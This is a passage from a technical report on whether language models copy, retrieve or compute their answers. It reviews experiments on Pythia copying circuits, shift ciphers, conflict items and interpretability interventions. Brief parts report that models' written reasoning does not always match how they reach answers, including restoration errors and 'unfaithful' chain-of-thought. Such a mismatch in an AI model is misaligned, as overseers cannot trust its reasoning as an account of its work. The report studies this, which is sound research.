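| Pythia-160M | 7.8% | 21.8% | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 69.4% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 61.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Pythia-12B | 82.2% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

With a ten-token prefix, every model of 410 million parameters or more was nearly perfect. Niu and colleagues conclude that copying goes beyond memorization.

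These prompts used common words. The team then repeated the test with tokens from across the tokenizer's vocabulary, measuring accuracy separately for each range of 1,000 tokens. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most common sequences of characters first, so a token with a low index is usually more common than one with a high index.

Accuracy fell as the index rose at every model size. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between index and accuracy was −0.76, so index accounts for about 58% of the variation between ranges. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy fell, not how far. Llama 3 models, which were trained on much more text, showed the same trend.

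Pythia's developers saved checkpoints of each model during training, so Niu and colleagues could see when copying appeared. The 12-billion-parameter model could barely copy after 512 training steps. By step 1,000 it could copy some sequences, mostly those made of common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens then narrowed, but it levelled off after about 20,000 of the 143,000 steps and was similar across model sizes. Niu and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models or more training would remove it.

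This result is a counterexample to the argument that a frequency gradient implies retrieval, because accuracy varies with frequency on a task that no stored answer can solve. It does not show that models compute their answers on other tasks, such as multiplying small numbers, where the training text may contain the answer.

### What token index measures

Token index is only a proxy for frequency. Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than the model later trains on, so a token with a low index may be rare in the training data. Tokens with different indices also differ in type, and include whole words, word fragments such as "struction", foreign characters and pieces of computer code.

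Two of Niu and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of token affects copying accuracy. The larger Pythia models copied common whole words more accurately than tokens from any index range, including the lowest. If the lowest range contains the most common tokens, frequency alone would not explain this difference. In the Llama models, accuracy dropped sharply at index 100,000, where the tokenizer's regular vocabulary ends and about 28,000 extra tokens for non-English text begin.

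Some tokens in a vocabulary hardly occur in the training text, so the model learns little about them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, avoided these undertrained tokens in their copying tests by shuffling the tokens of real documents instead of drawing from the whole vocabulary. Failures on undertrained tokens are an extreme effect of frequency. If each range of 1,000 contained a few more undertrained tokens than the last, average accuracy would decline smoothly even if the model copied all other tokens equally well.

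### Circuits for common and rare words

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), compared the circuits behind copying. It used actual word counts from the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained. The researchers kept only lowercase words that the tokenizer leaves whole, and made four frequency bands of 703 words with the same distribution of word lengths. A typical word in the top band is about 40 times as common as one in the bottom band. A control condition mixed all the bands in proportion to how often the words occur. Each prompt had a five-word prefix and a ten-word gap.

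To extract a circuit, the team used ACDC, an automated method that tests the connections between a model's components one at a time. It swaps the signal on a connection for the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated prefix. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC discards the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. The team extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three random samples of prompts per condition.

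In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, but two circuits from the same band had only 39% in common. Most of the difference between the circuits for common and rare words therefore came from the extraction method, which has to select among connections that can substitute for each other. If only one circuit had been extracted per band, this difference could have been mistaken for evidence that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism.

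To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those specific to one band and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. If the connections added for rare words did something special for those words, they should have helped little with common ones.

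Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core included the previous-token heads and induction heads described above. Connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% in Pythia-1.4B, so the result depends on the threshold for counting a connection as shared.

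Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the slightly larger size of the rare-word circuits. Rare words may need more of the model's redundant connections to reach the same accuracy.

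This kind of comparison also has to keep only the selected connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points, which would have hidden how incomplete it was.

### Swapping internal states

The team also tested the bands with interchange interventions, which do not depend on the extracted circuits. They ran the model on two prompts with different targets, moved the internal state at the last position from one run to the other, and checked whether the model then output the target of the prompt that the state came from. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so in at least 94% of cases, with almost no difference between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands.

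This evidence for a shared procedure is limited because the figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was often close to the output, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that point the state may already represent the answer. The result shows that the last layers treat copied words from all the bands alike, but earlier layers may have found those words in different ways.

### Agreement and a positive control

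Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, where the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number. Again the circuits differed in structure, but band-specific connections helped other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models they transferred less well than the circuits for common words. The unevenness in Pythia-1.4B's copying is therefore probably not a general feature of rare inputs. The team did not repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

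A comparison that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt apart from the final token, and look that token up in a fixed table that it had memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only copying, while removing multilayer perceptrons damaged only the lookup. The team then ran the same circuit comparison on these six models:

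| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and rare words in Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 37% | 97% |
| Copying and a memorized table in small models | 79% | 21% | −6% |

The last column shows how much accuracy condition-specific connections add in other conditions, as a percentage of what they add in their own. The method clearly separated copying from retrieval here, but these models used the same route for every prompt of a given type. The method might miss retrieval in a large pretrained model that retrieved only a small share of its answers.

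### How much gradient was left to explain

Accuracy varied little with word frequency in Bayat Makou and colleagues' four models above 70 million parameters. Each scored at least 92.9% in every frequency band, so its accuracy on common and rare words could differ by at most about 7 points. The right word was among the model's five most probable choices at least 99% of the time.

The team found no statistically significant effect of frequency on these models' accuracy, but their test could easily have missed one because it compared only three accuracy figures per condition. Even in Pythia-70M, where the figures for different conditions did not overlap, the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.036.

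Pythia-70M did have a steep gradient, with accuracy rising from 30% in the rarest band to 67% in the most common. Its band-specific connections helped other bands 81% as much as their own, the lowest figure of the five models. Swapping internal states worked only 47% of the time, but equally often within and between bands. These results suggest that Pythia-70M, which had the steepest gradient, also uses a shared procedure, though the evidence is noisier.

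The choice of words and model version may matter more than frequency. With the same prefix and gap lengths, Niu and colleagues measured 48.5% accuracy in Pythia-160M, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured at least 92.9%. The later study used only lowercase words. It also used the version of Pythia trained on text that still contained duplicates, because the other version copied less well. Either choice could contribute to the difference in accuracy, which is far larger than any difference between frequency bands in the larger models.

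Frequency did have a consistent effect inside the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how early each model reached its final prediction. This happened 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words, compared with 78% to 90% for rare words. The delay was longest in Pythia-1.4B, even though that model copied rare words accurately. The cause is unknown, but the delay would fit a single procedure that needs more layers when its inputs are less well learned.

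The study cannot show whether rare words are less well learned, because it compared connections between whole components and not the features inside them. If rare words were encoded noisily, two frequency bands could still use the same attention head, with the head receiving a clear signal for common words and a noisy one for rare words. The circuits would still transfer between the bands.

### One procedure or several

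Niu and colleagues conclude that copying is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm. Strictly speaking, they are right that it is not a symbolic algorithm, since one would treat all tokens alike. But their results do not show that models copy common and rare tokens by different procedures. They attribute the differences in accuracy to "token co-occurrence statistics", yet their experiment varied how common individual tokens were, and random tokens seldom occur together in text. A single procedure would produce accuracy that depends on token frequency if the model had learned some tokens better than others.

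The output prior could also produce a gradient in copying. Suppose a model gives weight w to the possibility that the text is repeating itself, and otherwise predicts ordinary text. Then:

P(target) = w + (1 − w) × p

P(rival) = (1 − w) × q

Here p is the target's probability in ordinary text, and q is that of the most likely alternative, such as a comma. Suppose q is 0.06. If w is 0.05, the comma gets a probability of 5.7%. A common target with p = 0.01 gets 6.0% and wins, while a very rare target gets 5.0% and loses. If w is 0.5, the rare target gets 50% and wins easily. The copying mechanism is the same in all these cases.

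On this account, accuracy should improve as the evidence of repetition grows, which fits the effect of prefix length in Niu and colleagues' results. Words often recur in ordinary text, so one repeated word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too. Niu and colleagues also inserted different random tokens into the two copies of the pattern, but left the token just before the target unchanged. This would not affect a rule that matched only that token. But with ten-token patterns, Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 84.4% with five inserted tokens and to 70.7% with ten. The model evidently uses more of the context than that one token to judge whether a pattern is repeating.

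The account also predicts that stronger evidence of repetition should narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare words. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added two solved examples of the copying task to the prompt, accuracy rose and the gap shrank in the three largest models.

The output prior probably does not explain the whole gradient, because Niu and colleagues still found a gradient when a ten-token prefix gave the model strong evidence of repetition. Some of the remaining errors may come from tokens that the model cannot reliably tell apart, since an induction head has to match a token before it can copy the next one. The evidence favours one copying procedure over separate procedures for common and rare words, at least for whole words in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The evidence is more limited for the rarest tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues analysed their lowest frequency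 band separately because it had too few suitable words to match with the others.

### A second route that copies concepts

Models have another way to copy meaningful text. Feucht and colleagues found that some attention heads, which they call concept induction heads, copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. They call the ordinary kind token induction heads. For example, a tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to copy the word, a token induction head attends to "w", the next token to copy, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", where the model has information about the whole word.

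To find concept heads, the team looked for those that raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced its first. They then disabled each kind of head in four models by replacing its activity with an average. In Llama-2-7B, the effects were:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
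| Translating words and giving synonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it wrote "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines". Feucht and colleagues compare this to a form of dyslexia in which a patient read "canary" as "parrot". Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effects were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

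Both routes take the answer from the prompt, so neither is retrieval as defined here. But the concept route relies on what the model has learned about a word's meaning, and it may have learned less about rare words. The model could then use both routes for a common word, but would depend mostly on token heads for a rare word or a meaningless fragment. Accuracy would then rise with frequency even if token heads copied every token equally well. This could also help explain why whole words did better than every index range in Niu and colleagues' tests. If this is right, disabling the concept heads should narrow the gap by reducing accuracy more on common words than on rare ones.

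## Tests that need only the model's answers

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model and read its replies can still test whether the model retrieves its answers or computes them. The evaluator can put familiar parts into new combinations, lengthen the problem, examine the wrong answers, or choose questions whose familiar answer is wrong. These tests work on commercial models with secret weights, although the evaluator may have to estimate what was common in the training text.

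### Familiar parts in new combinations

A crossed design varies how often the components appear in the training text separately from how often their combination appears. For multiplication, it needs pairs of common numbers that appear together in the training text, pairs of common numbers that don't, and the same two kinds of pair for rare numbers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has stored the answers to 90% of the pairs in its training text. Suppose also that its computation succeeds 98% of the time with two common numbers and 81% of the time with two rare ones, as in the earlier example of misread numbers. If a model has both routes, and answers correctly whenever either one works, then

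accuracy = s + (1 − s) × c

where s is the probability that it has stored the answer and c is the probability that its computation succeeds. The three accounts then predict:

| | Retrieval only | Noisy computation only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common numbers, seen pair | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Common numbers, new pair | about 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Rare numbers, seen pair | 90% | 81% | 98% |
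| Rare numbers, new pair | about 0% | 81% | 81% |

If a model only retrieves answers, its accuracy depends on whether it has seen the pair, whereas if it only computes them noisily, its accuracy depends on how common the numbers are. If it does both, having seen the pair adds 17 points when the numbers are rare but less than 2 points when they are common, because memory helps most where computation is weak. An evaluator who tested only common numbers would probably miss the retrieval.

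Wei and colleagues followed this logic when they controlled how often verbs appeared in training, and BERT did better on new pairs as the verbs became more common. With a commercial model, the evaluator cannot be sure that a pair is new. A model that computes its answers can also fail on new combinations, as Wang and colleagues' transformer did when the second step of a question required a fact that had never been used in that step before.

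New questions are often also harder. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues asked models to construct finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Models solved 84% to 90% of the problems from public sources but did much worse on unseen ones. Some of the unseen problems combined several interacting constraints, so greater difficulty may explain part of the drop.

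A simpler design compares each familiar question with a slightly altered version. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) counts a model as memorizing if it solves a puzzle but fails a version with small changes that requires the same reasoning. This controls for difficulty better than comparing unrelated questions, as long as the altered puzzle is no harder than the original.

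### Longer problems

If a model computes with noise, its accuracy should fall as problems require more steps. If it retrieves stored answers, the number of steps should not matter in itself, since the answer to a long calculation is as easy to retrieve as the answer to a short one. On the mixed account, accuracy should generally fall with the number of steps, but the model should do better on familiar long problems than on unfamiliar ones of the same length.

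Longer problems are usually rarer in training text. There are 8,100 multiplication problems with two two-digit numbers, 810,000 with two three-digit numbers and 81 million with two four-digit numbers. Training text covers a smaller share of these problems as the numbers get longer, so a model that only stored answers would also get worse with length.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a steep decline of this kind. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy approached zero on larger problems. They argued that models match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training, and that errors compound from step to step. Both explanations predict the decline, so we can't use the decline to tell them apart.

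Their training experiment is more informative. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Noise alone would not produce such a sharp boundary, so GPT-3 had probably not learned a procedure that worked for numbers of any length.

A better test uses a task in which the longest problems are not the rarest. In shift ciphers, for example, a shift of 13 takes the most steps but is also the most common in text.

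### Reading the wrong answers

A model that makes a mistake while calculating should give an answer consistent with that mistake, while one that retrieves answers should sometimes give the stored answer to a similar question. On the mixed account, both kinds of error should occur, with stored answers more common when the question resembles a familiar one.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, looked for such errors by making small changes to 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. The altered problems were also harder, so the drop alone is weak evidence of retrieval, but some of the individual errors are better evidence. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12.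 In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and each has to sit next to the person who presents before or after them. The answer is now 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still gave 1/12.

That answer does not show that the model remembered 1/12, because a model that overlooked the order of the presenters and then calculated would get the same result. Claude's written solution did roughly that. Changing the number of people to 12 would distinguish the two explanations. The right answer would be 1/55, the same mistake would give 3/55, and a remembered answer would still be 1/12.

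An answer of 3/55 would come from a familiar method applied where it does not belong. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that dividing answers into memorization and reasoning is too coarse for cases like this. They treat memorization as the extreme case of matching a task to a familiar template. This report counts a misapplied method as computation, but also as a warning that the model may keep using a method where it no longer works. Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, but they counted misapplied methods as memorization and based the estimates on inspecting only 20 errors.

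A partly correct answer can also make a model look more capable than it is. Dziri and colleagues point out that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and that its first digit is closely related to their first digits. A model that answers 484 to 23 × 18, which is 414, has the first and last digits right. It may have made one mistake in a full calculation, or used two shortcuts and guessed the middle digit.

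When a model writes out its steps, the evaluator can compare them with its final answer. If the steps contain an error but the answer is right, and the model never mentions a correction, the answer must draw on something besides those steps. Dziri and colleagues call this a restoration error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search of later models that found restoration errors only on questions that had probably leaked into the training data, as expected if the models were retrieving memorized answers.

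A model can also recover from an error by going back to the question. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) inserted wrong numbers into the written solutions of three models. The models recovered more often when the inserted number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. GPT-4 also recovered more often when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text. Recovery is therefore better evidence of retrieval when it happens more often on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones with similar errors.

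### Questions whose familiar answer is wrong

In a conflict item, the question closely resembles a familiar one but has a different answer. The retrieval account predicts that accuracy on such items will fall as the original becomes more familiar, the reverse of the usual gradient. The noisy encoding account predicts that accuracy will rise as usual, because the model reads familiar material more reliably. On the mixed account, a strong computation should sometimes override the stored answer, so the reversal should shrink when the model can work through the problem before answering.

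Current models still fail some of these tests. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested models on atomic chess, a variant in which a capture also blows up the surrounding pieces. They chose 200 positions in which the strongest ordinary chess move would be a disastrous mistake in atomic chess. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to choose moves in these positions, their choices cost them 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances in atomic chess as in ordinary chess. More reasoning reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move would fail under atomic rules, then played it anyway.

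The difference was hard to see in positions that Co and Konuganti had not selected for conflict. This suggests that familiar moves were interfering, not just that the models were worse at atomic chess, which is much rarer than chess. Co and Konuganti call the effect policy-level memorization. The models need not have stored an answer for each position, since a general habit of playing good chess moves would have the same result.

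An output prior also predicts that accuracy will fall on conflict items, because the familiar answer is often a common one. Several checks can separate it from retrieval:

- **Vary the frequency of the answer and the question separately.** An output prior favours a common answer whatever the question. Retrieval favours the answer that went with this question in training.
- **Disguise the question.** If new names and wording make the question unfamiliar but leave the same candidate answers, the pull of a stored answer should weaken while the output prior stays about the same.
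- **Measure the output prior directly.** Questions that contain no evidence for any answer reveal which answers the model prefers by default.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. They made nearly 63,000 such prompts from 248 countries and territories, and separately counted how often the country and capital names appeared in the models' training text. The models gave the real capital more often when the training text mentioned the country often. An output prior could explain that, because the capitals of such countries tend to be mentioned often too. But the models were also less likely to repeat the false capital when it was a common name such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir. An output prior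 for common names would have had the opposite effect, so stored associations explain the results better. Capitals have to be memorized, so the experiment shows what retrieval looks like when it is the only source of the familiar answer.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell measured a prior directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026). They gave small models random strings of letters, presented as coded messages, and asked which shift had produced them. Since the strings had no meaning, no shift was a better answer than any other. Each model still clearly favoured some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single small shift, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

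Cheng and colleagues treat a model's preference for one answer over another as the sum of two parts:

log-odds of the answer = log-odds from the prior + evidence from the question

An evaluator could estimate the prior from meaningless items and then test whether it is strong enough to explain the errors on conflict items. Any pull towards the familiar answer beyond what the prior explains would be evidence of retrieval. Cheng and colleagues have not yet applied the method to questions that contain real evidence, where the second part is harder to estimate.

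### The shift-cipher study of 2024

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, combined several of these tests. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter words at every shift from 1 to 25, writing out one letter at a time. The words ranged from likely ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The team set out four patterns in advance:

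- A model that follows the rule exactly should get everything right.
- A model that follows the rule with noise should do worse as the shift requires more steps.
- A model that memorizes should do much better at 13, the shift most common in text.
- A model that relies on the probability of the answer should do better on likely words.

GPT-4 showed all of these patterns except the first. At a shift of 13, its accuracy was 26% on nonsense words and 70% on likely ones. Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again as the shift approached 25. The rise near 25 makes sense if GPT-4 could shift letters in either direction, because moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one. The other two models showed similar trends.

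Prabhakar and colleagues then fitted a regression to GPT-4's answers:

log-odds of a right answer = a + b₁ × log probability of the answer + b₂ × log probability of the coded text + b₃ × frequency of the shift + b₄ × shift + b₅ × smaller of (shift, 26 − shift)

The last term counts the steps in the shorter direction. Every factor except the probability of the coded text had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The p-value for the frequency of the shift overstates the evidence, because the regression used thousands of answers but only 25 shifts, and one of them, 13, is far more common than the rest. Anything else unusual about 13 would also count as an effect of frequency.

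A shift of 13 is unusual because moving forward 13 letters gives the same result as moving back 13. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved the right number of letters in the wrong direction. With a shift of 22, for example, "e" stands for "i", four letters forward, but moving the wrong way gives "a", four letters back. This mistake doesn't change the answer at a shift of 13, so GPT-4 could do better at 13 than at 12 or 14 even if all three were equally common in text.

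The wrong-direction errors are good evidence of computation, because a stored answer would not be wrong in this systematic way. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on the same problem with numbers in place of letters, but averaged 32% on letters. It could evidently do the arithmetic but was unreliable at applying it to the alphabet.

### Why the recovered answers matter more than the spike

The jump in accuracy at a shift of 13 is ambiguous, like any frequency gradient. GPT-4 may have memorized some of the coded words that people post online, along with their solutions, or it may equally have had more practice at shifting letters by 13 places.

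More informative evidence comes from comparing GPT-4's written letters with its final answers. For each type of word, the team sorted 100 words by whether the letters and the answer were right:

| | Likely words, shift 4 | Likely words, shift 13 | Nonsense words, shift 4 | Nonsense words, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters right, answer right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Letters right, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
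| Letters wrong, answer right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
| Letters wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |

For likely words, GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters in 55% of all cases at shift 13 and 34% at shift 4. Among only the words with wrong letters, it recovered 65% at shift 13 and 46% at shift 4.

These recoveries account for most of GPT-4's success at shift 13. It wrote all the letters correctly for only 16 of the 100 likely words, yet gave the right answer for 70. Practice at letter-by-letter conversion could explain the spike in accuracy at this shift, but it should also have made the written letters more accurate. Getting the right answer after writing the wrong letters requires another source of information. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second route at shift 13, directly from the coded word to the answer, which it could use when the written letters were wrong.

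The output prior is one such source. If the letters spell "staz", a preference for real words could turn them into "stay". That probably explains many of the recoveries on likely words at both shifts. It could also explain the difference between the shifts if GPT-4 got fewer letters wrong per word at 13, such as one instead of three. The table does not show how many letters were wrong.

The nonsense words rule out this explanation for at least some of the recoveries, because a preference for real words would make the model less likely to produce "xcbrouw". GPT-4 still recovered 19 of the 84 nonsense words with wrong letters at shift 13, compared with 1 of 79 at shift 4, a gap too large to be chance.

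This second route is unlikely to be retrieval, because almost no training text would contain a nonsense word alongside its coded version. GPT-4 more likely learned a direct way to shift letters or short fragments by 13 places from the many examples online. That counts as computation, because it works on new words. Stored solutions may also have helped with likely words. An evaluator could check this by comparing accuracy on words that often appear in coded form online with accuracy on equally common words that do not.

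Later models do far better on the same task. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 18 models on likely words from the 2024 study. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged between 93.6% and 98.4% across all 25 shifts, depending on how much reasoning it did, which leaves little room for accuracy to vary with how common a shift is. The researchers also had models write strategies for three example questions and condense them into general instructions. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 405B improved from 44% to 61%. Among the largest models, the gains were greater on uncommon shifts.

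A description of the method would not help a model that could only retrieve answers, so this result suggests that the model did worse on uncommon shifts because it had less practice with them. However, accuracy on common shifts also had less room to improve. At a shift of 10, GPT-4o often confused the positions of "s" and "t", which are next to each other in the alphabet. Noisy encoding would cause this kind of error, which again suggests that the model computes its answers.

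### Majority, minority and invented laws

US states disagree on some legal questions, so their laws are a good source of conflict items. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker gave models a legal rule and simple facts to apply it to. The rule was one that most states follow, one that few follow, or one the researchers had invented. They covered damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, and wrote the facts so that changing the rule changed the outcome.

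The models did best on majority rules, worse on invented rules, and worst on minority rules. If accuracy depended only on how familiar a rule was, they should have done worst on the invented rules. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance may depend more on similarity to the training data than on general legal reasoning, and that common rules may interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them.

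The evidence of interference is more convincing than the broader conclusion. No training text could have contained the answers for invented rules, so the model must have answered those questions correctly by applying the rule in the prompt. A model that can both apply a stated rule and recall the usual outcome could do this and still sometimes give the majority outcome. It is less clear why interference affected minority rules more than invented ones. Legal writing often discusses a minority rule alongside the majority rule, so a question about a minority rule may trigger recall of the majority rule more readily than a question about an invented rule would.

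The test used only 8 to 12 sets of facts for each area of law, and some rules may be harder to apply than others. The number of states that follow a rule is also a rough measure of how often the rule appears in text. For example, California is one of the few states that refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements, but people write about its rule often.

### Counting different things

Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested whether a model's ability to count the items in a list depends on what the items are. They asked four models, all older than the current frontier, to count addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest types was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

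Each model counted 80 lists of each type. If all six types were equally hard and a model's true accuracy was 50%, chance alone would still separate the best and worst types by about 14 points on average. The results for o3 and Claude are therefore much stronger evidence than the other two.

Ríos-García and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The differences for o3 and Claude hardly changed when the prompt named the separator between items or when tags marked each item. Another control gave every list the same number of tokens, but it is less useful because a list of symbols then had to contain around 14 times as many items as a list of chemical names. A name averaged about 41 tokens and a symbol about 3.

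They conclude that language models approximate algorithms instead of implementing them, because a true counting algorithm would ignore what the items mean. Like the original argument from a frequency gradient, this rules out only a model that follows the algorithm perfectly. A model could count by a sound procedure and still lose track more often with some kinds of item. They also did not measure training frequency, so their results do not show that the models counted common things better.

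The wrong answers are more informative about the method. In early trials, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, compared with the 10% expected if the last digit were random. The models seem to have estimated the length of many lists and given a round number, as an output prior would encourage. Estimation is a form of computation, but it is not counting, and an evaluator could not tell the two apart from accuracy scores alone.

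### The irrelevant-clause test, repeated

GSM-Symbolic tested models on school mathematics problems with new numbers, which turned out to be larger than the originals. It also tested them on problems with an irrelevant clause added, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. GSM-Symbolic takes such drops as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that follows familiar patterns may also use a number from the irrelevant clause.

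The creators did not release these problems, so a re-run in March 2026 used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy again fell by about as much as in the original study. However, many of the added clauses were not clearly irrelevant. For example, some mentioned a second price for the same item without making clear which one applied. GPT-5.5 judged the clause irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no loss.

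Most of the original drop may therefore have come from models making reasonable guesses about unclear questions. But a language model did the filtering, so it could also have removed clauses that confuse language models but not people. A second, less strict model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drop still disappeared. People would have to answer the discarded problems to settle this. If they also disagreed about the answers, that would show the questions were unclear.

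## Tests that look inside the model

An evaluator who has a model's weights can look for the steps between a question and its answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the country where Marseille is?" As with Dallas and Austin, a model may work out the country first or go straight from Marseille to Paris. Only the first route needs France, an intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The evaluator can check whether the model represents France, then remove or replace that representation and see what happens to the answer:

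| | Computation | Retrieval | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for France | Present before the answer | May be absent | Usually present |
| Remove France | The model fails | The answer is still Paris | The answer is sometimes still Paris |
| Replace France with Japan | The answer becomes Tokyo | The answer is still Paris | The answer sometimes becomes Tokyo |

Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient's symptoms to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were active. When the team suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits the main alternative diagnosis. The result comes from one textbook case, but it is what one would expect if the model reached its answer through a diagnosis.

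The absence of an expected step is weaker evidence, because a model may compute the answer another way. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". It wrote "BOMB" without first representing the word internally. Separate pathways each supplied a letter, and the letters were combined only in the output. Although the intermediate step was missing, the model is very unlikely to have stored an answer for that phrase.

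### Swapping the country in a two-step question

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, ran the replacement test on Qwen2.5-7B for 1,038 cities that the model knew, using prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Shalev Merin used the model's activity on cities in 25 countries to find the directions that distinguish one country from another, then removed from them anything that merely identified the city's name. Replacing only this part of the activity with the corresponding part for a city in another country made the model answer with that country's capital in 79% of cases. Replacing the activity along random directions, or along the directions for the city's name, had almost no effect.

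This is good evidence that Qwen does not usually go straight from the city's name to the capital. But each country has one capital, so directions that separate countries may also separate capitals. The swap could therefore have replaced a capital that the model had already looked up. Using the same directions to change the answer to another question, such as which currency the city uses, would help rule this out.

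### Why a readable value may not matter

A probe, the small classifier introduced earlier, can detect a value without any intervention. Probing is popular because it is easy. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information present in networks, and they caution that researchers still need to consider what its presence implies.

In Shalev Merin's experiment, a simple readout at the last token of the prompt identified the country 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the model's entire internal state at that token, at any layer tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer. The model used the country at the city's name, not at the end of the prompt, where researchers would normally probe.

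A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If a network holds only copies of the digits 4 and 3, a probe trained to report their sum can learn that larger digits go with larger sums, and will do better than chance. Almost anything in the prompt can leave such a copy. Shalev Merin tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times, and could identify a colour word from an irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time using the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

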